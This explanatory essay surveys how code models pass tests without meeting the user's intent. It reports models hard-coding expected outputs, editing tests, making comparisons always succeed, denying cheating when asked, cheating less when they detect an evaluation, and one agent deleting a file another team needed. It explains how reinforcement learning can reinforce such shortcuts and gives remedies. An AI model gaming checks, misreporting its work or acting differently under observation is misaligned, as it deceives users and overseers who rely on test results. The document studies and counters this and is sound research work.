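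The rules named the mistakes in the drafts, so it is fair to object that tests based on them were bound to do well. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that their final check was broader than the rules, and that the rule-based tests missed some faults. For example, the rule for a function that splits a list into chunks required a chunk size of at least 1. Sonnet tested a size of 0, which already caused an error, and missed the failure at −1. On HumanEval+ tasks, whose descriptions are fairly complete, listing the rules brought no advantage. Both results fit the explanation that the rules help by supplying what the request left out.

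The size of the advantage over the edge-case instruction is less certain. In a later run through a different service, Sonnet caught all 30 faulty drafts with that instruction alone, up from 18 in the earlier run. In that later run, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 caught only half.

A model can try to write the missing rules itself. Sonnet wrote rules from the requests alone, and tests based on those rules caught 47% of the faulty drafts. For a function that limits a number to a range, it wrote a rule for when the two ends of the range are equal, but none for when the lower end is above the upper one, which was the case the faulty draft got wrong. When the researchers asked for error conditions and boundaries first, the resulting tests caught every faulty draft but also rejected a third of the correct ones. One invented rule required a Roman numeral converter to reject "iv" because it was in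 lower case, although the real rules allow it. The better prompt made the model consider more edge cases, but the model still had to guess what the user wanted in them.

### The case for conventional defaults

A code model's guesses are often good, because they follow convention and most users want conventional things. Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed usually wants one copy of each item left. Users leave such details out because they expect the listener to know them, and answering a question about every one would take longer than writing the code by hand. Even some of the "wrong" guesses in these studies are defensible. When Sonnet had to test edge cases of a function that turns a positive number into the letters of a spreadsheet column, it assumed all three times that 0 should cause an error. The reference program returned an empty string, but many programmers would also choose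 an error.

But as with Flash Fill's ranking, following convention only helps users who want the conventional behaviour, and a wrong guess is harder to notice in code. When Flash Fill guesses wrong, the wrong text appears in a column that the user can look through. A missing check in `paginate` has no visible effect until someone requests page 0. It is also harder to find by reading the code than the choice in the `split_money` draft, where a careful reader could see the line that returns an empty list. Tests that the same model writes from the same request are likely to leave the same gap, and passing them all then makes the program look more settled than it is.

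The model can keep its defaults, but it should say which ones it used. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, Opus 4.8 wrote a function that expands ranges such as "3-6" into lists of numbers, and told the user that it had not handled negative numbers, which did make the function crash on "-3-5". Such notes are useful only if they are selective. If a model flagged clear requests as readily as Claude 3.5 did in Orchid, its users would soon learn to skip the notes.

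## Solutions that work only on the tests

The draft of `paginate` handled page 0 incorrectly because the request didn't cover that case. A program can also be wrong because the model that wrote it special-cased the tests.

### What counts as special-casing

A program special-cases a test if it meets three conditions. First, part of its code detects the tested input or detects that a test is running. Second, the program would fail the test without that part. Third, the user's goals give no reason to treat that input differently from similar ones. In the extreme case, the program hard-codes the expected outputs, and removing the special cases leaves no working program.

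Suppose a user asks for a function that says whether a year is a leap year, and tests it on 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 1900 (no). The calendar's rule is that leap years are divisible by 4, but a century year also has to be divisible by 400. All three of these programs pass the tests:

| Program | 1900 (tested) | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4, and century years also by 400 | No | Yes | No |
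| Divisible by 4, except 1900 | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| Divisible by 4, except all century years | No | No (wrong) | No |

The first program's branch for century years is ordinary edge-case handling, because the calendar requires it. The second program special-cases 1900. The third is a genuine but wrong generalisation, because it handles the 1900 test with a rule that could have been right.

Error rates don't distinguish special-casing from an honest mistake. For a user whose dates all fall between 1900 and 2099, the program that special-cases 1900 is never wrong, while the honest generalisation is wrong about 2000. If a programmer knew that range and wrote "except 1900" as a deliberate shortcut, it would not count as special-casing, because the user's needs would justify it.

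Other behaviour that people call cheating can still produce a general program. A model may recite a leap-year function from its training data, which makes the task a poor measure of skill, but the function still works for 2100. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied models that looked for an existing fix instead of working one out. Even after Gui closed off the ways the answer could leak, nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. The objection to a fix found this way is how the model got it, since the fix itself may be correct on every input.

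A model could instead write "divisible by 4" and edit the tests so that the expected answer for 1900 is yes. The program would then be wrong on an input that the user did test, and no failing test would show the error.

Some programs are hard to classify from their code. Suppose a function has to read a message from a network connection. Networks often deliver a message in several pieces, so correct code keeps reading until the message is complete. But the tests use a stand-in that always delivers the whole message at once. A function that reads only once passes every test, then loses the ends of long messages in real use.

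That function does not check whether it is being tested, so by the definition above it does not special-case. It would if it checked for the stand-in and had no working code for real connections. But the same single-read code can come about in two ways. The model may have failed to account for messages arriving in pieces, as human programmers often do, or it may have read the test file and written a single read because that was enough to pass.

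### Program repair before code models

Automated repair tools, which had no information about users' intentions, had this problem long before code models did. Such a tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, tries many small edits, and returns a version that passes the tests. GenProg's developers reported that this influential tool had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those fixes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* and found that faulty checking scripts had accepted patches that failed the tests. GenProg had produced patches that passed for only 18 of the bugs, and correct patches for only two. Two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, had produced correct patches for two and three bugs.

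Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test checks its output, removing the feature makes the tests pass. The researchers built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, to show how little the tests required. Kali found at least as many correct patches as each of the earlier tools.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, had repair tools patch students' attempts at small exercises using one set of tests, then graded the patched programs with another. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a test in the second set as to fix one. Beginners who corrected their own programs also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the beginners.

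These tools had no written request and no model of what the user wanted. They stopped when they found a program that passed the tests, and far more wrong programs than right ones could pass. Overfitting of this kind can therefore happen without any intention to cheat.

### Checking with held-out tests

Smith and colleagues held out their second set of tests, and *EvalPlus* (2023) did the same for code models. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) describes EvalPlus as extending standard programming benchmarks with better tests so that scores no longer overstate correctness. The EvalPlus researchers generated about 80 times as many tests for the HumanEval benchmark and took the expected outputs from checked reference programs. Models' scores fell by as much as 29%, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the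 old tests overtook it on the new ones.

Few of those failures can have come from special-casing, because the models had not seen the tests originally used to grade their programs. Held-out tests detect wrong programs regardless of what caused the error.

They also catch some kinds of special-casing much more easily than others. A lookup table fails almost any new test. The program with an exception for 1900 is wrong on only three of the 500 years from 1900 to 2399 (2100, 2200 and 2300), so it passes 20 randomly chosen tests about 89% of the time.

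A tester can do much better by choosing inputs close to the visible tests, because a special case stops working there. Trying another century year, such as 2100, exposes the exception at once. Renaming the objects that a task mentions works for the same reason. But a program can pass a test and fail on nearby inputs without special-casing anything, as the line 5x − 6 does in the squaring example, so someone still has to read the code.

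### What changes when models see the tests

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) measured how much code models gain from seeing the tests that will grade their programs. It used 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, with 854 tests. Five fairly small models each wrote programs with none of the tests in the prompt, with about half, and with all. In two further versions, the prompt showed the tests but added "You must NOT use them to write your code". The table gives, for three of the models, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, meaning that the program passed all of the task's tests.

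| Tests in the prompt | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| About half | 42.6% | 41.2% | 39.5% |
| About half, with use forbidden | 39.9% | 40.5% | 37.8% |
| All | 54.7% | 50.7% | 49.2% |
| All, with use forbidden | 56.8% | 50.0% | 52.4% |

Special-casing can't explain most of the gain from seeing half the tests. A program that only stored the answers to the visible half would fail the other half, yet Phi-4 solved 19 percentage points more tasks. It must have learned something from the visible tests that also held for the hidden ones. When the prompt contains all the tests, no hidden tests remain to check the program, so the further gain of 12 points could come from better information, special-casing, or both. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not observe overfitting to weak tests, but BigCodeBench's tests are unusually thorough.

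The researchers also picked more than 30 tasks where the programs had changed a lot and examined them by hand. Models most often used the tests to settle details that the request left open. One task called for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, every model wrote a program that expected a local file as an ordinary path, such as `/home/user/data`. With tests, their programs handled only addresses that begin with `file://`.

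I would not call that special-casing, since file addresses are a reasonable reading of the request and the programs work for all of them. But the request also covers ordinary paths, which the new programs reject. The tests supplied a detail missing from the request, and the models treated it as the whole requirement.

In another task, the program had to raise an error if some data was missing. OpenCoder got this right when given half the tests. When given all of them, it wrote a program that substituted an empty dictionary for the missing data, so the error never occurred. Ben Sghaier and colleagues classify this as hard-coding, because one of the extra tests contained the same empty dictionary. The example is doubtful, because Python programmers often make this substitution, and because special-casing should at least pass the tests, whereas here the substitution made the program fail.

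Showing a model the tests could also make its code worse without changing the code's outputs. For one task, Phi-4 wrote four reusable functions when it had no tests and a single block with at most one helper when it had them, and both versions passed.

Forbidding the models to use the tests made little difference to their scores, but it did change the code that some of them wrote. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between Phi-4's programs and those it wrote without tests was 50 when it was allowed to use the tests and 64 when it wasn't. For GPT5-nano, the similarity was about 56 in both cases. The researchers conclude that models routinely use the tests anyway. But it is not clear what obeying the ban would involve. The tests show that local files will arrive as `file://` addresses, and a model that had read them could ignore this only by writing a program that was likely to fail.

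### Misjudging the intent and disregarding it

A learner misjudges the intent when it misreads what the user meant by the tests and writes a program that fits that reading. It disregards the intent when it can tell that its program doesn't do what the user wants, but satisfies the tests anyway. A code model can disregard the intent because it also reads the request and can often explain what the user wants, but a repair tool like GenProg can't, because it never represents the intent.

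A learner that misjudged the intent needs another example or a clearer request, but one that disregards the intent may special-case the new example too.

The finished program is often the same in both cases, as with the stream reader, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them. One check is to give the model the same task without the tests, or with the rule stated in words, as Liang and colleagues did in their control. If the model then writes the intended program, it had the skill, though it may still have misread the original prompt. Comments in the code can be more direct evidence, because a model that has only misunderstood the task has no reason to write that a branch exists to satisfy a particular test.

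A researcher can also change something unrelated to what the user wants, for example by offering the model a way to stop without finishing or telling it that it is being evaluated. A model that special-cased the tests because it misread the task should still do so after such a change, so if the special-casing disappears, the model probably had not misread the task.

When a solution works only on the tests, asking the model whether it cheated may be of little use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, so a denial is weak evidence of an innocent mistake.

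### When the tests contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried to rule out legitimate passes by changing the tests so that the intended program would fail them. It used 103 hard algorithm problems from an existing benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and 349 real bugs in multi-file software projects from another, SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected output, for instance from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so that f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

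A model that does what the request says should fail, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating and the ideal score is 0%. By default, the prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to change the tests. Models had up to ten submissions and heard which tests had failed. GPT-5 had these cheating rates:

| Tasks | One-off tests | Conflicting tests |
|---|---|---|
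| Algorithm problems (LiveCodeBench) | 2.9% | 1% |
| Bugs in software projects (SWE-bench) | 76% | 54% |

On the software projects with conflicting tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of tasks and o3 in 49%. Part of the gap between these results and those on the algorithm problems arises because the model could edit the tests on the software projects, but had no tools on the algorithm problems and so could not edit them there.

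ImpossibleBench measures whether a model follows the request or the tests when the two contradict each other. It does not measure how a model resolves ambiguity, because the intended program fails these tests, whereas it would pass tests that were only ambiguous. A model could score 0% by always following the request and still special-case the tested inputs when tests are sparse and the general solution is difficult. In ordinary projects, a developer may also want the model to follow a test over the description, since the test may be newer and more precise.

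How often models cheat can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the algorithm problems with conflicting tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so it seems harsh to call either choice cheating. The next asked the model to follow only the specification. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both of these prompts. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain any faulty test, and under it GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. None of the prompts significantly changed how well the models did on the original problems.

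Prompts made less difference on the software projects. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate with conflicting tests from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Special-casing was one of four ways models passed the tests. They also edited the tests, made comparisons succeed regardless of the values, or had the program track earlier calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful attempts into these categories. With conflicting tests on the software projects, each category made up more than 14% of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3, so special-casing accounted for between 14% and 58%. For the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, edits to the tests made up more than 79%, so special-casing accounted for less than 21%. With one-off tests, OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time, which makes sense because a stored answer can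 satisfy a single wrong test but can't satisfy two that contradict each other.

Some of the programs contain comments that suggest the model disregarded the intended behaviour. In one program, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a comment introducing special handling for a test, which it named. In another, GPT-5 wrote that an object counts as equal to any string in order to satisfy the tests.

Other cases are less clear. One task asked for a database tool to stop using two outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both it and the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model, used to detect cheating, accepted the explanation.

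The conflicting tests should be better at excluding misunderstandings, since no reading of the request lets f(2) be both 4 and 5. But some of them are less contradictory. In one, an error message has to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that needed it. A message that mentions both names passes, and arguably does what the request asked. The researchers checked that each altered test for the software projects rejected the original fix and an empty change, but a test could pass both checks and still accept a reasonable program. The reported rates may therefore include some honest solutions.

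Changing what models could see or do also lowered the rates, sometimes at a cost:

- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored the lost performance. It helped most with Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but models could still special-case.
- Letting models flag an error and stop lowered GPT-5's rate with conflicting tests from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.

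The option to stop provides some of the best evidence about intent, because it doesn't change what the user wants and a model has to detect a problem before it can report one. GPT-5 could apparently detect most of the contradictions that it had otherwise worked around. But the invitation to report errors may also have led it to check for them, so the drop from 54% to 9% doesn't prove that it had detected them all before.

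Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Special-casing a test requires understanding enough of the surrounding code, which is easier in a simple task. This is the opposite of Gui's pattern for leaked answers, which is another reason to distinguish the two behaviours.

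Automated monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, where a special case is easier to overlook or explain away.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The models tested in ImpossibleBench are now old, and the newest ones generally do better on similar tests. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how a model behaved in testing before its release. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on impossible coding problems, the closest match to ImpossibleBench. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

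In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often different developers' agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with other rates reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
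|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures cover much more than special-casing. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the tasks are quite different and Gray Swan's can be completed honestly.

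Prompts can reduce cheating, though not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where cheating mostly meant finding the answer instead of solving the problem. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall. Eight models still cheated under it, and prompts against cheating made four models cheat more.

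Low cheating rates are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when its input suggests a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this in an environment designed to encourage cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%.

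The added sentence did not change the task, so a model that had misread the task should have kept cheating. On that reasoning, misreading explains at most about a fifth of Fable 5.2's shortcuts. But the sentence might have made the model read the task more carefully, or suggested that good behaviour was part of the assignment. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, comes from a couple of days' work in a single environment. An earlier title described the model as paranoid, but peralice withdrew it.

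Anthropic's own testing also found signs that its newest models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and found evidence in 43% of audit transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the awareness makes the model more honest, tests that it recognises will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

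Measured cheating rates also depend on the test environment. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same cheating rate, but on a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss because it described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. On a separate programming task with an exploitable scoring system, Fable 5.2 tailored much of its optimisation to the inputs used for scoring, which comes close to special-casing.

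## How training against tests changes the choice

A code model's prior comes first from code that people have written. Developers then train most coding models further with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, usually by running tests, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This training can make special-casing common in a model that rarely did it before.

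### Every passing program earns the same reward

If the reward is 1 for passing both of the earlier tests, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9, and 0 otherwise, then x², 5x − 6 and the lookup table all earn 1. The reward therefore doesn't indicate which of these programs the user wants. Training still changes how often the model writes each one, because an update can only reinforce programs that the model produced.

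Bayes' rule leaves the ratios among consistent programs unchanged, but reinforcement learning changes them. In a simplified version, the model has a score for each kind of program and writes that kind with a probability proportional to e^score. On average, one update changes a score by

step size × probability of that kind × (its reward − average reward).

Two kinds of program that both pass the tests get the same reward, so the more common kind gets the larger increase in probability. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 10, starting from invented probabilities.

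| Kind of program | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60% | 98.4% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Special-casing | 4% | 0.9% | 4% | 8.9% |
| Failing | 36% | 0.7% | 95% | 89.5% |

On the easy task, special-casing becomes rarer even though it passes the tests, because the general program gains so much more. On the hard task, both become more common, but special-casing goes from 4 times as common as the general program to more than 5 times, and further updates widen the gap.

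Making a task harder affects the general program more than a table of stored test answers. Storing the answers to two visible tests takes two lines of code, whether the function squares a number or computes income tax. The general program for income tax is much harder to find, and with so few tests it is also far longer than the table.

A real model uses the same parameters for every task rather than keeping separate scores for each, so training on thousands of easy tasks with general solutions can make general solutions more likely on hard tasks too. But a common training method gives rare successes extra weight. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a version that samples eight attempts at each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one attempt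 passes on a hard task, it gets a value of about 2.65, seven times the roughly 0.38 that each pass gets on an easy task where seven attempts pass.

A group of attempts provides no training signal if all of them pass or all fail. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens to 43% of groups when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and to 66% when the chance is 5%. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 1% of attempts and never special-cases. About 92% of its groups then contain no pass, so training has little effect. If the model also special-cases in 10% of attempts, about 61% of groups contain a pass, but ten out of eleven passing programs are special-cased, so training mostly reinforces special-casing.

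### Models that list the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for this pattern in tasks where a special case is easy to recognise. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, and the instructions ask for a pattern in the trains' attributes.

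In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "a train goes east if it has a red car" fits both labels. So does the lookup table "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", but it gives no prediction for a third train. A checker that only compares the answer with the given labels accepts both.

The researchers' second checker renames the objects, turning train0 into t1 and car0 into c1, but a red car stays red. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, while the list fails because it refers to a train0 that no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The renamed task has the same structure, so a rule that uses only the trains' attributes cannot fail by bad luck, as it might on a new set of trains. The check also needs only the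 model's answer, so it works even when developers keep the model's reasoning private.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, with 250 tasks in each. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct rules on hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts on hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
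| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder tasks, as expected from the frequency argument. Across all models, about 40 came from the easier half of the tasks and about 460 from the harder half. One small model, GPT-5-nano, produced nearly three quarters of the total, so the combined figures mostly describe that model. But GPT-5-mini showed the same trend on its own. At high effort, 70% of its shortcuts were on the hardest quarter of the tasks.

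GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts when it had more room to reason, with 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding and exploiting gaps in the checker. The model also found more real rules, and its share of correct rules on the hardest tasks rose from 8% to 44%. Both can increase if the model falls back on a list when it can't find a rule. At low effort, it failed to give a correct rule for about 230 of the 250 hardest tasks and submitted a list for none of them. At high effort, it failed on about 140 and submitted a list for 59 of them. Perhaps at low effort it submits a wrong rule without checking it, while at higher effort it notices that the rule fails and switches to a list, which is certain to pass. The researchers could not test this because they could not see the model's reasoning.

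Some of the lists looked like rules. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Each named car identifies a train, so the rule is still a list of trains. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for a rule, and this was the easiest way to write a list as one.

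### What the comparison of models can show

Every model that took shortcuts had been trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, though the researchers only presume this of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which the researchers classify as not having had this training, took no shortcuts. This is consistent with the training causing the shortcuts, but the models differ in many other ways.

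GPT-4.5 and GPT-5-nano, for example, differ in age and in whether they reason at length before answering. Reasoning length alone could matter a great deal, because GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low effort despite having the same training as at high effort. The Ministral models also wrote fairly short answers, only 47% to 61% of which were valid in the logical language. Training against a checker evidently doesn't always produce shortcuts, since OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B had that training and took none, although they generated more text than GPT-5-mini did at high effort.

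OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 make a better comparison because, according to Helff and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter versions had the same training setup except that OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, which is still only 1.3% of the tasks.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the checker. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the training tasks for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the checker that compared labels, and the other from the checker that renamed the objects. The researchers scored both copies with both checkers throughout training.

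For roughly the first 250 steps, the copy trained on labels scored about the same under both checkers. Then its score kept rising under the label checker but levelled off under the renaming checker. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with renaming.

The late divergence fits the idea that the model had to produce lists by chance before training could reinforce them. The experiment shows that a weak checker can produce shortcuts in a model of this kind and that a better one can prevent them, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. It used one run per checker, a small model, and tasks from a single domain where listing the answers is unusually easy.

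### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A released model had already shown similar behaviour on real programming tasks. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model occasionally special-cased tests when working as a coding agent. It most often did this by returning the expected values directly, and sometimes by changing the tests to match its program's output.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically began by trying general solutions, running the tests and debugging. It resorted to special cases after repeated failures, particularly when it couldn't find a complete solution, when tests had conflicting requirements, or when edge cases didn't fit a general approach. This resembles GPT-5-mini's lists on the hardest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labelled its special cases with comments like those Zhong and colleagues later found in its code.

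Anthropic attributed the behaviour to *reward hacking* during reinforcement learning, which means earning the reward in a way that its designers did not intend. This explanation deserves some weight because the company's automated classifiers found the pattern in the training transcripts. But the card reports no rates and no comparison run with a different reward. User testing had missed the problem because special-casing was infrequent in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts.

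Before the release, Anthropic changed the training in ways that it says significantly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. It also advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions in their prompts, and to watch for many cycles of editing and testing on one file, comments about particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. Prompting and monitoring happen after training, so they don't remove any tendency the model has learned. Monitoring comments also works only if the model keeps writing them.

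### Hiding the tests

The most direct remedy is to keep the tests that determine the reward hidden from the model. A lookup table must contain the tested inputs to pass, and a model without access to them will almost never write such a table. Training therefore has almost no passing lookup tables to reinforce.

Mehta and colleagues used hidden tests to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing project. Hidden tests checked the requested change, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. The reward was

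R = (fraction of the requested checks passed) if every test of existing features passes, and 0 otherwise.

A program that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns a reward of 0.25, but a program that breaks any existing feature covered by the tests earns nothing, even if it passes all 12. This rule blocks the trick that GenProg's patches relied on, because deleting a tested feature reduces the reward to zero.

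Partial credit solves the problem of silent groups because training can still favour the better of two incomplete programs. If the tests were visible, a model could raise its reward by hard-coding the expected answers one at a time, but hiding the tests removes most of that risk.

After training, the model did better on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for fixes to real projects, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks can take many hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

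The model also seemed to test its own work differently after training. One task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous functions, such as `func(a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. Before training, the model wrote a program that handled only the anonymous form, and it tested only that form. The program passed all of the model's own tests but failed both sets of hidden tests. After training, the model first tested the named example from the request, then tried multi-line parameter lists and other variations.

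Mehta and colleagues argue that hidden tests encourage this, because a model that can't see the grader's tests has to work out from the request what they might check. The explanation is plausible, but they selected their examples from tasks that the model solved only after training. They also did not measure special-casing or report a comparison run with visible tests, and they work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

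Detailed requests probably also contributed. Each project task came with explicit requirements, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what must not change. Hiding tests withholds information that a model could legitimately use, and models solved fewer tasks when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests. A full written specification replaces much of that information. If developers hide the tests and leave the request vague, they will often penalise a model for a reasonable guess that doesn't match the tests.

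Hidden tests still give every passing program the same reward. Over many tasks, a model could also learn which kinds of input graders usually check, and neglect the others.

### Writing tests that catch more wrong programs

Better tests reduce the number of wrong programs that earn the reward. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method for generating such tests from faulty code.

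1. A language model writes many programs for a problem. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, with one example of each pattern of passes and failures.
2. The language model sees several of these faulty programs and writes new tests meant to make at least one of them fail.
3. A separate program discards tests whose inputs break the problem's rules.
4. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the system keeps a test only if some faulty program fails it.
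5. The system groups tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks tests from every group, so that it doesn't keep forty tests for the same mistake.

In the leap-year example, a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 would lead to a test on a year like 1900, and one that rejects all century years would lead to a test on 2000.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems, using roughly 40 tests per problem in each condition. They also compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that gave a little credit for passing some tests. These are the resulting scores on LiveCodeBench:

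| Tests used in training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| New tests | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| New tests without the check for valid inputs | 66.0 | 67.2 |

The new tests alone added 2.4 points with the number of tests held roughly constant, which suggests that the choice of tests accounts for most of the gain. The last row shows why validity matters. The check rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and the researchers found by hand that about 10% of the rest were still invalid. A correct program can fail an invalid test, and under an all-or-nothing reward a single failure reduces its reward to zero. Partial credit helps because the program still gets some reward for the tests it passes.

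Zhang and colleagues intended their method to reduce reward hacking, but they measured general programming ability and did not count how often the model wrote special cases. The faulty programs contain the mistakes a model makes when it tries to solve the problem, and tests designed to catch those mistakes may miss a deliberate exception for one input. The method also requires a correct reference solution, which is available for competition problems but not for most everyday requests.

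### Checking that the answer survives a change

Helff and colleagues' renaming check is also a remedy, since it can supply the reward during training. It works because renaming the trains should not change the answer. Similar checks exist for some programs. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function should return the same result for any two years 400 years apart. The program with an exception for 1900 fails this check because it returns false for 1900 and true for 2300. A tester can run the check without knowing whether either year is a leap year.

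The program that rejects all century years passes the same check, because it wrongly rejects both 2000 and 2400. The check detects a dependence on one particular input but misses mistakes that repeat every 400 years.

Lists can survive renaming too. A model could cover every example by listing the attributes of each eastbound train, as in "it has a short red car and a long blue one, or it has two green cars". Renaming doesn't change colours or lengths, so the list would pass as long as no westbound train matched a description. A checker could catch it by adding new trains or penalising long rules. Renaming is also a change that should not affect the answer, and for many functions, such as one that applies a company's discount policy, nobody may know of such a change.

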